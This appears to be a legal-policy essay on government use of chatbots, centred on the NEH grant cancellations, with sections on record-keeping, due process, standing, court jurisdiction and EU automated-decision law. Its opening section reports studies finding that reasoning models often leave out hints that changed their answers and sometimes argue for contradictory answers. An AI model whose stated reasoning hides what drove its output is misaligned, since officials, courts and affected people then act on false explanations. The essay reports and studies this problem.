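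Models that write out their reasoning before answering can still leave out what influenced their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave two such models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it omitted the hint than when it mentioned it, so a long explanation is not evidence of a faithful one.

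The hints were artificial, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found a similar fault with ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models paired questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Some models answered "Yes" to both and argued plausibly each time, occasionally changing the facts to fit. The rate of such unfaithful pairs was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These models are all old now, but the wide range means that an agency can't assume a rate for its own model without testing it.

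Suttle and Lillis gave models legal disputes to decide in 2026, and their results add indirect evidence. Where swapping the order of the parties changed the winner, the order had helped produce the verdict, so an explanation that discussed only the merits would be incomplete.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When it gave models hints that were hard to exploit without several steps of working, they nearly always wrote those steps down. Written reasoning may therefore be a good guide to how a model reached its answer when the task is difficult enough to need it. Labelling a three-sentence grant description is probably too easy for this finding to apply.

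### Officials reconstruct their reasons too

People are also poor at reporting why they decided something. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave federal judges the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran later gave to GPT-4o. Sympathy for the defendant, rather than precedent, swayed the judges. But *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016) reports that the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendants' characteristics.

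Courts accept this. They presume that officials acted properly, and since the last of the *Morgan* cases they have been reluctant to question officials about their thinking. Federal judges also fail this test, so it would be odd to reject every model's explanation for failing it.

But the comparison helps an agency less than it may seem to. An official who signs a reason has at least considered whether it is good enough, can be questioned about it, and will find it awkward to ignore in the next case. None of this happens when the official pastes in the model's sentence unread. That is also when faithfulness matters most, because the model's workings alone determine which grants are flagged. If the official has checked the case and formed a view, the explanation only has to express that view, and how the model reached its result hardly matters.

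### A record with no chatbot in it

A court can compare the stated reason with the real one only if it has the documents. On 29 September 2025 the government filed what it certified as the administrative record of the NEH cancellations. McMahon counted 27 documents, all generated by the NEH. (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* gives 23, and the docket shows that four were added in December, which probably explains the difference.) None of the documents identified the criteria for choosing which grants to cancel or the people who had applied those criteria. They contained no trace of the keyword searches, the prompt or ChatGPT's answers.

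On 18 December McMahon ruled that this was not the whole record. The record has to include everything that the decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered", so DOGE's material belonged in it. The missing material included the shared spreadsheet at the centre of the review. She reasoned that without such material she could not judge the decision on its actual grounds, as *Chenery* requires, or tell whether anyone had examined the relevant data, as *State Farm* requires.

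Four days later, McMahon found in her *Order* (2025) that the government had not reviewed the files in good faith. She told it to search the files of every agency and individual involved, including their text messages, and to produce Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson for questioning. On 16 January 2026 the government handed over about 3,700 more documents. The court learned of the use of ChatGPT from these documents and the testimony.

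This took more than eight months from the first lawsuit, and it depended on the kind of claim. The government had argued that the plaintiffs were limited to the administrative record. McMahon disagreed because theirs was mainly a free speech case, in which questioning witnesses is normal. Someone who claims only that an agency decided carelessly will usually have to work with the file the agency produces unless they can show that something is missing, which is hard to do for a chatbot's answers when nothing in the file mentions a chatbot.

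### What the grantees were told

The grantees received none of ChatGPT's explanations. In the notice, which McMahon reprints, DOGE told each "NEH Grantee" that the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that it "materially fails to comply" with its own terms. DOGE also said the NEH was moving its money "in a new direction in furtherance of the President's agenda". It cited an executive order of 19 February 2025 about cutting activities that no statute requires, but did not mention DEI in the notice.

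The wording seems to have come from somewhere other than the spreadsheet. McMahon's *Opinion and Order* (2026), a February ruling on which documents the government could withhold, describes Fox asking a DOGE lawyer to "draft grant termination language for NEH's programs". The lawyer replied with proposed grounds for cancellation and text about appeals. In another email, the NEH's leaders acknowledged to DOGE that some grants had received no individual analysis.

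There were two sets of grounds for cancelling the plastics history. The grant was listed as DEI on the spreadsheet because the industry had influenced municipal officials. According to the notice, it had broken its terms and no longer suited the agency. McMahon didn't decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, but it is fairly clear how the rules would apply. Under *Chenery*, a court would look at the notice, since it contains the grounds the agency gave. The charge of breaking the terms would then fail under *State Farm*, because nobody had made such a finding about individual grantees. A change of priorities is a real consideration, but the notice didn't explain why this grant conflicted with the new priorities when about 40 others did not. *Department of Commerce* also applies, because the documents show that DOGE chose grants by their supposed connection with DEI and by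 which president was in office when the NEH awarded them.

Sending grantees the spreadsheet explanations instead would have been more honest and more useful to them. The historian of plastics could have replied the same day that building codes are not DEI. Kémy Adé could show that her Canadian refusal was wrong because the letter listed specific duties she had never performed. A grantee can't do much with a reason like "needs and priorities". Agencies that worry about lawsuits have an incentive to give the vague version, which is a good reason to require them to disclose the model's explanation even when it is embarrassing.

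### Are prompts like private thoughts?

An agency may object that a prompt is part of its internal deliberations. American courts recognise a "deliberative process privilege", which protects advice and discussion before a decision so that officials can speak frankly. HUD relied on this privilege when it withheld documents about its tool for reviewing regulations. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington held that such deliberations are normally not part of the administrative record.

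Some prompts deserve this protection. Asking a chatbot to criticise a half-formed proposal is much like trying it out on a colleague, and officials may stop doing it if every attempt could appear in court.

Fox's prompt, by contrast, worked as a rule, because he applied the same question to 1,162 grants and the answers determined which ones went on the list. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Supreme Court distinguished protected advice from documents that contain an agency's effective law and policy, which the public may see. A prompt that sets the criterion for a whole class of cases seems to belong in the second group. The answers belong in the record because the decision-makers used them. The argument that disclosure discourages frank advice barely applies to them, since a model's output won't become less frank because a judge may read it.

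McMahon rejected the privilege in her February ruling, though she did not discuss prompts. The government was withholding 96 documents, some of them as deliberative. She held that the privilege does not apply to documents that bear on the government's purpose when the plaintiffs are challenging that purpose. Other documents concerned only paperwork after the decision. She ordered the government to produce all 96. Her reasoning would cover a prompt in a discrimination case, but it helps someone less if they allege only a careless mistake. That person's better argument is that the prompt was a working rule.

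None of this helps if the official saves nothing. Fox's prompt and the answers still exist because he kept them in a spreadsheet.

### Studies that nobody could find

Sometimes the explanation seems reasonable but the evidence behind it doesn't exist. *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), by Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, deals with such a case. Since 2010 Congress has funded local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. Three quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has "proven effective", and the rest is for testing new ones. On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published new terms that required every grantee to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Three days later it cancelled nearly all the existing grants.

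Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, looked up the seven articles that HHS had cited about body literacy and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be invented, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that one of the real articles concerned sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, although HHS had cited it for a point about adolescents.

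Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support" the claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He was describing how the citations look, and did not find that anyone at HHS used AI, let alone which model or how. Crosscheck's summary that a judge "found" HHS had built its policy on nonexistent citations is also too strong, because the ruling was preliminary and Cooper wrote "appear".

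The citations were only one of the problems. HHS had acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, and had given no reason for making every grantee adopt it. It had required an abstinence-only approach without addressing evidence that this generally doesn't work. It had also told grantees to avoid "DEI" and "gender ideology" without defining either. Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, held that the policy was probably arbitrary under *State Farm* and stopped HHS from implementing it until a final ruling. He did not restore the cancelled grants, because that claim may belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

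Cooper didn't need to know whether a chatbot had written the footnotes, because an agency that cites a study has to have one either way. His objection to undefined terms also applies to Fox's prompt. He quoted an earlier ruling, which said that courts had found decisions arbitrary because they relied on concepts such as DEI without adequately defining them. A model's explanation can't fix that, since it only shows that the item fits some meaning of the term.

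### Could models make government easier to scrutinise?

Language models have mostly made official reasons worse so far, but Nicholas Caputo, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues that they could improve them. Governments need experts whose work judges and legislators can't easily follow, an old problem that Caputo calls the "capability-accountability trap". Requirements for records and reasons were meant to solve it, but in his view they have grown until the procedure itself is hard to follow. When the Environmental Protection Agency recently revised its limit on fine particles in the air, changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

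Caputo argues that accountability depends on "scrutability", which means that outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. He reads the Supreme Court's recent decisions as an attempt to restore scrutability by moving power to institutions that people can understand. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), for example, the Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo agrees that government has become too hard to understand, but thinks this remedy sacrifices expertise that the country needs.

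He would instead use models to make the record easier to understand. A model could translate technical material, point out the assumptions behind a conclusion, and let a judge or a citizens' group question a record too long for them to read. He also proposes three legal changes. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system it uses, recording the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, as part of the administrative record. A big enough change to the model would count as changing the rule it applies, and would require a new procedure. And courts would defer to agencies for having properly audited their tools, rather than for their expertise. Together these would form the "Fourth Settlement", following the expert commissions of the railway age, the Administrative Procedure Act and the era of judicial deference to agencies on complex science.

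This proposal has much in its favor. Software could check footnotes like those in the HHS case for every agency document, at almost no cost. A dossier would also have required Fox to write down what DEI meant and how he had tested ChatGPT's answers. He had neither defined DEI nor tested the answers, and a court would have seen from the start that those entries were missing.

But the argument depends on complexity being the obstacle to scrutiny, and in the NEH case the obstacle was concealment. Fox's prompt is easy to understand, yet a federal judge had to issue several orders to get it. Models make it easier to understand what an agency discloses, but they don't make it disclose more. A dossier helps only if officials admit to using a model, and Caputo's rules fit a permanent, official system much better than a person with a spreadsheet and a ChatGPT account.

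Models are also risky as interpreters, because a judge who asks one to explain an agency's reasoning may get a plausible account that the agency never had in mind. *Chenery* forbids lawyers from supplying a better reason afterwards, and a helpful model could supply one without anyone noticing. Caputo wants such systems grounded in the administrative record and tested for each use, which would reduce the risk. Page references that a clerk can look up would reduce it further.

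Deference to audits is the weakest of the three proposals for content judgments. An audit needs correct answers to compare with the tool's, and an undefined question has none. Even a sound audit only shows how often the tool is right. If it is right 95 times in 100, the other five people still need a reason that addresses their own case, and a court that defers to the audit may never read that reason. Caputo can reply that one good evaluation covers thousands of decisions, while hardly anyone audits human officials. That supports requiring audits, but not treating them as a substitute for reasons. Audits also need experts to carry them out, and Caputo himself observes that the federal government is shedding experts just as it adopts AI.

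His more speculative idea is that courts might one day verify a model's reasoning directly, which is impossible with people. A crude version is already possible. An investigator could take the grant for discussions of Chinese American veterans' service and run the prompt 50 times with the words "Chinese American" and 50 times without them. If the share of "Yes" answers dropped sharply without those words, the ethnic group was helping to produce the answer, regardless of the explanation. The test requires the exact prompt, the exact description and a version of the model that the supplier still offers, so an agency that wants its decisions tested this way has to save all of these when it decides.

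## Notice, objection and the way into court

Saved prompts and answers help an affected person only if that person learns they exist. Kémy Adé could suspect that a model was involved because the Canadian immigration department had mentioned generative AI in its refusal letter. The NEH grantees had no such clue. In the notice McMahon reprints, DOGE told them that it could not follow "the traditional notification process" because of "exceptional circumstances". It also warned of a possible audit and invited "only urgent questions".

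### What an objector needs to know

An objector needs five pieces of information, and the agency can supply them only if somebody saved them when the model answered.

| Information | What the person can do with it | What the agency should save |
|---|---|---|
| That the agency used a model | Look for a model's typical mistakes and ask for the rest | A note in the file, made at the time |
| Which model and version | Test whether it makes this kind of mistake | The product, version, date and settings |
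| The prompt | Object that the criterion is undefined or legally wrong | Every message in the conversation, including abandoned wordings |
| The text supplied | Show that it was incomplete, outdated or about somebody else | The exact text, not a link to it |
| The answer | Quote the work against it | The whole reply, and the replies to any repeat runs |

The text supplied to the model is often the most useful item for an ordinary person. A scholar who learns that ChatGPT was given three sentences about a project can, without knowing anything about language models, send the full application and point to the relevant page.

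Getting this information from an unwilling agency is slow. The usual tool is the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal agencies' records, but the government denies that DOGE is an agency under the Act. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute that began with a watchdog group's request for DOGE's records. According to *Court grants cases on DOGE data dispute, prisoners’ rights* (Howe and Dallas, 2026), the justices will consider what orders trial courts can issue in such disputes.

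### Why running the prompt again is not enough

An agency that kept no record of its exchange with a chatbot cannot reliably reproduce the answer by asking again, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and suppliers change and withdraw models. The chatbot may also have used material outside the official's prompt, such as earlier messages in the conversation, stored details about the user, or web pages it found that day.

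If a model answers "Yes" to a grant description 60 per cent of the time, an objector who runs the prompt once has a 40 per cent chance of getting "No", so a single contradictory answer proves little. About 60 "Yes" answers in 100 runs would show that the label was not much better than a coin toss, which is a good argument against relying on it. If all 100 answers were "No", the original answer might have been a fluke, or the supplier might have changed the model, and without the version number nobody could tell which. Repeat runs are evidence of how reliable a model is, but they can't replace a record of what it originally answered.

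Courts offer limited help once the record is gone. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The American Council of Learned Societies asked McMahon to penalise the government for the lost messages. She criticised the officials' record-keeping but refused, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages, so the loss had not harmed their case, and they had not shown that anyone deleted messages to keep them out of the lawsuit. She followed a 2025 appeals court decision that even gross negligence does not allow a judge to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable.

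Someone whose case depended on a deleted ChatGPT conversation could show harm more easily than the NEH plaintiffs. Proving why an official deleted it would still be very hard. A rule that requires officials to save the conversation as they work is therefore much more useful than a penalty after it has been deleted.

### How much process is due?

The US Constitution forbids the government to deprive people of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Due process normally requires the government to tell them what it intends to do and let them respond. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out how to decide what procedure is enough.

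George Eldridge was receiving federal disability benefits when officials concluded from medical reports that he could work again. They sent him their provisional conclusion with reasons and invited a written reply, then stopped the payments. He could have a full hearing only afterwards, and argued that he should have had it first. The Court considered three things:

- the private interest at stake
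- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far additional safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disability benefits do not depend on financial need, that medical reports are fairly reliable evidence, and that hearings before every termination would be expensive. But it also relied on recipients' ability to see the information the agency had used. An agency that hides the prompt and the model's answer can't claim that its procedure is as good as the one in *Mathews*.

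The Court did not turn its test into arithmetic, but a rough version shows the logic. An additional safeguard is worth having when

V × (e₀ − e₁) > C

where V is the value of what the person may lose, e₀ and e₁ are the chances of a wrong decision without and with the safeguard, and C is the safeguard's cost per case. Suppose an unemployment claim is worth $8,000, and letting the claimant comment on a model's draft ruling reduces wrong refusals from 5 per cent to 3 per cent. The safeguard is worth $160 per case, so half an hour of an official's time would easily be justified. The formula undervalues the claimant's side, because somebody without savings may lose their home while waiting for $8,000.

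For Nevada's planned unemployment appeals, this suggests that the claimant should receive the draft and the evidence it cites before the referee signs. The documents are already electronic, so sending them costs almost nothing. Low rates of appeal and reversal, which an agency might raise as an objection, are weak evidence of accuracy if people don't know enough about a decision to see that it is wrong. The reversal rate also depends on which decisions are counted. In *Mathews*, it was 58.6 per cent of the decisions appealed to a hearing but 3.3 per cent of all decisions.

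The same test seems to strongly favour the humanities grantees. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, says her grant required her to take leave from her teaching job. Benjamin Holtzman, a historian at Lehman College, says his grant prohibited him from teaching and left him without other income. The risk of error was high, as the Roman laws project shows. An email with the proposed label and two weeks to reply would have let grantees correct the worst mistakes. The government had an interest in saving money, but waiting two weeks would hardly have affected the savings.

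But *Mathews* applies only if the person has a protected interest, which for a grant usually means "property". In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a property interest requires a legitimate claim of entitlement, not just a hope. Someone already receiving a statutory benefit has such a claim. The Court has not settled whether a first-time applicant does, though many lower courts accept that they do where the law guarantees the benefit to everyone who qualifies.

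A grant is harder to claim as protected property. In *S & D Maintenance v. Goldin* (1988), the Second Circuit, which now has the NEH appeal, was reluctant to treat an ordinary government contract as protected property. It distinguished contracts from interests marked by extreme dependence, like welfare, or by permanence, like academic tenure. Holtzman depended heavily on his grant, but only for a year. McMahon's ruling did not rest on a property claim. An author whose book is removed from a school library has an even weaker claim, because no author is entitled to have a book kept there.

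### Idaho, Arkansas and Houston

Courts have already dealt with public bodies that used a formula to make decisions and could not explain the results. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho after a new formula cut the budgets for their care. The notices did not properly explain the cuts, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld an order that protected the old budgets until the state sent adequate notices.

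Once the plaintiffs had the formula, they could examine how the state had built it. Officials had used records of past spending but discarded most of them because entries were missing or implausible. In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. This case is the best precedent for someone challenging a chatbot, because the judge considered both what the state had told people and whether its tool worked.

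A challenge in Arkansas relied on a different argument, the lack of proper public notice. Nurses there used to judge how many hours of home care a disabled person needed, until the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm in 2016. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. It later emerged that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which had affected hundreds of people. But in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm because the department had probably failed to notify the public properly before adopting it.

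An official who writes one prompt for a thousand cases is also adopting a general criterion, so an objector could argue that the public should have had a chance to comment. But the federal Administrative Procedure Act exempts grants, benefits and contracts from its public comment requirement, so an objector in those areas would have to rely on another statute or the agency's own rules.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers' jobs depended partly on a score that a private company calculated from pupils' test results with secret software. The teachers could not check their scores, and even their expert, who had much more access than any teacher, could not reproduce them. The district explained that correcting one teacher's score could change everybody else's. Judge Stephen Smith let the due process claim go to trial and suggested that the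 right remedy was to stop using the scores for decisions about jobs, not to make the company reveal its secrets. The district settled later that year, so there was no final ruling.

None of these decisions binds courts nationwide, and two of the three came before a full trial. But they show that judges will not accept "the computer calculated it" as an explanation when a person's care or job is at stake.

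### How a chatbot differs from a secret formula

Secrecy is easier to remedy when an agency uses a chatbot. The official wrote the prompt, usually in plain language, so the agency can disclose it without revealing anything that belongs to the supplier. Anyone can read and criticise Fox's question, whereas a teacher in Houston needed a statistician.

Disclosure also achieves less with a language model. Idaho's formula fully determined each budget, so once it was public, an objector could put in the correct figures and calculate what the budget should have been. A prompt only partly determines a model's answer, and nobody can trace the rest through the model's weights.

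A chatbot's answers are at least separate from one another, so correcting the label on one grant doesn't change any other label. An agency therefore can't claim, as Houston did, that one correction would disturb everybody's result. That lowers the burden on the government that courts weigh under *Mathews*.

The Houston teachers needed to reproduce their scores because they had no other way to check them. Anyone can check a content judgment against the work itself, so reproducibility is essential only when the agency's sole evidence is the chatbot's "Yes".

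### Who can sue?

A person with a good objection still needs the right to bring it to court, which US lawyers call standing. The plaintiff must have suffered an injury that is traceable to the defendant's conduct and that a court can probably remedy (Barron, 2026, *Woonasquatucket River Watershed Council v. U.S. Department of Agriculture*).

People who lose a grant meet this test easily. McMahon held that the cancellations had caused them a concrete economic injury, and that scholarly associations could sue for their members. Barron's court, the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, also found that organisations receiving federal money through another grantee met the test. Lee Jasperse, whose fellowship at a historical society depended on NEH money, was in a similar position. But McMahon dismissed the claims about closed programmes and future funding, so a scholar who only hoped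 to apply to a closed programme would probably fail.

When an agency uses one process for everyone, such as one prompt for a thousand files, the people affected share a grievance and can more easily sue as a group. McMahon allowed the class action partly because the same few people had applied the same criteria to all the grants within days. She contrasted this with an employment case against Walmart, in which thousands of local managers had made their own decisions.

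It is harder to settle who can sue over a removed book. A pupil who wants to borrow the book and can't has the clearest injury, but may graduate before the case ends. Parents can sue on their children's behalf. Authors and publishers can argue that the district has cut them off from their readers, and in 2024 a federal judge in Florida let both bring free speech claims over removals in Escambia County. A resident who only disapproves of the removal has no such injury.

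An author who has standing still needs a usable legal claim. The federal Administrative Procedure Act covers federal agencies, not school districts, so an author can't use it to argue that Mason City acted carelessly. The author is left with state-law remedies and the Constitution, but some courts regard a library's collection as the government's own speech. A false "yes" about a novel may therefore be harder to challenge than a false "Yes" about a grant, even if it is easier to prove.

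### The Tucker Act

The government's main procedural defence in grant cases is that the plaintiffs sued in the wrong court. The Tucker Act of 1887 lets people sue the United States over contracts, but claims above $10,000 must normally go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court awards money but has no general power to order an agency to withdraw an unlawful decision, and it can't hear free speech or equal protection claims of the kind the grantees brought.

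The government argues that a grant is a contract, so a dispute over its cancellation is a contract dispute. McMahon applied the usual test, from *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), under which a claim belongs exclusively in the Court of Federal Claims only if the plaintiff's right comes from a contract and the remedy sought is essentially money. The NEH grantees relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's power, and asked her to cancel the notices, so she kept those claims.

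Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court made the claim that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious more vulnerable. In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), the Court suspended an order requiring the government to keep paying education grants, reasoning that the Administrative Procedure Act does not let a district court enforce a contractual duty to pay. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (August 2025), Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote for a split result, under which district courts could probably review the guidance used to choose which grants to cancel, but probably not the cancellations themselves.

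The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, conceded that these orders "appear to foreclose" its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, while preserving the issue for appeal. McMahon saw no reason to decide them, because success would have given the plaintiffs nothing more than they had already won. She would wait for a full Supreme Court decision. The best-known ruling on ChatGPT in government therefore does not decide whether an agency acts arbitrarily when it relies on ChatGPT's answers. (In 2025 she had found that the plaintiffs would probably win under the Act, but only to the extent that this claim depended on the free speech violation, and she did not yet know about ChatGPT.)

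Barrett's distinction could help future plaintiffs. A prompt that an agency applies to every grant works much like guidance, so plaintiffs could ask a district court to set aside the prompt and leave the individual cancellations to the Court of Federal Claims. No court in these cases has ruled on this argument. It would also have been harder to make at the NEH, because the Act covers only agencies and it is unsettled whether DOGE is one.

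### The appeals courts in 2026

The appeals courts have not agreed on which court should hear grant cases. In January the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, lifted an order restoring climate grants. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Climate Grants Were Legally Canceled, Appeals Court Says* (2026) reports that the court relied on the two Supreme Court orders. Despite the headline, the court decided that the trial judge lacked jurisdiction, not that the cancellations were legal.

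The First Circuit has taken a middle position. In March it found a broad pause in federal funding arbitrary and capricious, but held that the trial judge could not order the government to pay. Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026) warns that the claims court may be unable to repair the harm either. On 7 August, in *Woonasquatucket*, the First Circuit held that several agencies had probably violated the Administrative Procedure Act by freezing whole categories of grants already awarded, according to Venable's *First Circuit Allows Broad APA Relief Against Federal Funding Freeze* (2026). Again, it would not let the judge order payment. By then the agencies had terminated some of the grants, according to Guillén's *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (2026).

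These First Circuit rulings are the most helpful to someone who objects that an agency decided thousands of cases without looking at any of them. But they concern freezes, and the court may soon have to deal with cancellations directly. In October it heard the government's appeal against an order restoring Harvard University's research funding. The government's lawyer argued that "there's no First Amendment right to money," according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court* reports that the judges seemed sceptical that the case belonged in the claims court.

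In September 2025, three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the Environmental Protection Agency's cancellation of climate grants, part of a $20 billion programme. The majority held that claims of arbitrary cancellation were "essentially contractual", according to the Climate Litigation Database. The full court later withdrew that decision. On 4 August 2026, in *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* (2026), six of ten judges voted to block the cancellations because the agency had probably violated the statute that required the spending.

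The short judgment does not mention the Tucker Act. Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* infers that the judges thought the trial court had jurisdiction, since they could hardly have upheld its order otherwise. The inference is fair, but courts give little weight to unstated jurisdictional rulings. The judgment also rests on a spending statute and does not revive the claim an NEH grantee would need, that an agency decided carelessly.

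Trial courts elsewhere have continued to refuse to hear such claims. In June a federal judge dismissed the main claims over cancelled solar grants in *Arizona v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) because they were "contractual in nature". Law360's *Ill. Judge Says Claims Court Must Hear DEI Grant Fight* reports that an Illinois court sent a dispute over two education grants to the claims court but found that it could probably still hear the free speech claims.

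Free speech claims have done better. Guillén's *Trump asks Supreme Court to let him terminate DEI research grants* (2026) reports that in August the administration asked the Court to overturn a ruling that cancelling grants as "DEI" violated the First Amendment. The ruling came in *Thakur*, a case brought by University of California researchers, from which McMahon took her definition of DEI as a viewpoint. The Court declined to hear the case on 16 November, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The refusal leaves one of McMahon's main authorities in place, though it doesn't mean that the justices agree with the ruling.

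The Court may still settle the question of jurisdiction. On 2 November the government asked it to review the Washington decision, and one of the two questions in the petition is whether the Tucker Act requires the climate grantees to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Johansson (2026), in *EPA climate grants*, reports that as of 3 December the justices had not decided whether to take the case. If they take it and the government wins on that question, a grantee who complains only that a chatbot misread a project will probably have to sue for breach of contract. The judge would then decide whether the grant agreement allowed the cancellation and how much money the government owes, and might never need to consider whether anyone should have relied on the chatbot.

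## Laws written for automated decisions, applied to these cases

The American grantees and authors had to base their complaints on constitutional rights and statutes much older than chatbots. Europe and Canada have rules written for automated decisions, and the US government has given its agencies instructions on AI. Three of the recorded cases can test how much these rules would cover if each case had happened where the rule applies. Mason City took *Friday Night Lights* out of its school libraries, DOGE cancelled a grant to the Whaling Museum & Education Center, and Canada's immigration department refused Kémy Adé's application for permanent residence. The first decision was about a book, the second an organisation, and the third an individual.

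### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has protected information about identifiable people since 2018. Article 22, reprinted in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Public bodies will usually need a law that authorises the decision, and that law must contain suitable safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, gives the right to human intervention as an example. People can complain to their national data protection authority,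 go to court, and claim compensation for damage.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions*.

The obvious way around the prohibition is to have a person sign the decision. The CJEU considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender refused the loan. The Court held that the score itself was the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" and that people would lose protection if the score counted only as preparation. The lender could not explain the score,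 and the agency could claim that it had not made the decision.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU accepted the German court's description of the lender's heavy reliance. In other cases, someone would have to prove heavy reliance. The evidence would be strong for the NEH, where a "Yes" nearly always led to cancellation, and much weaker for the VA, which had not cancelled most of the flagged contracts by June 2025.

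The ruling doesn't perfectly fit an official's use of a chatbot. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas an official who types the prompt and signs the letter works for a single body, which has everything it needs to explain its decision. A court could therefore decline to extend the ruling and ask only whether the official's review was genuine. But an applicant is no better off with an official who always follows a chatbot than with a lender who always follows a score, so the test of strong reliance should apply here too.

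### What the person must be told

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much a person can find out about an automated decision, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes. The CJEU answered this in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation given to the person must enable them to understand and challenge the decision.

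Data Protection Report summarises this as a right to know the procedure and principles the company applied to the person's data. The company doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If it claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court can examine them privately and decide what the person may see. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

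A public body that uses a chatbot needs only a few minutes to disclose the prompt, the text it supplied and the answer. But it can't describe how the model produced the answer, and the model's own explanation is no substitute. The Court's suggestion about different data is more practical, because the body could rerun the prompt with one fact in the application changed.

### Who Article 22 leaves out

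Article 22 wouldn't help Buzz Bissinger, who wrote *Friday Night Lights*, because Mason City made no decision about him. Nor does losing one district's copies affect an author as much as a refused loan affects a borrower. The book's title may still count as his personal data, since it identifies him and EU courts interpret the term broadly. The pupils who lost access to the book did not appear in the data.

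The whaling museum has no rights under the GDPR either, because the regulation protects living individuals. A scholar with a grant for her own book would have those rights, since a description of her project is information about her. Two grantees in Fox's spreadsheet with the same prompt and the same "Yes" would therefore have had different legal protection if one was a person and the other an organization.

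Article 22 is meant to protect people like Adé, but the department says an officer verified the content of her refusal. She would have to show that the officer drew strongly on the model's output, and the false job duties in the letter would help her. But the SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that settled the outcome. If the model only summarised her file and the officer then compared the summary with the criteria, a court might find that the officer made the decision.

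### The United Kingdom's new version

The UK kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

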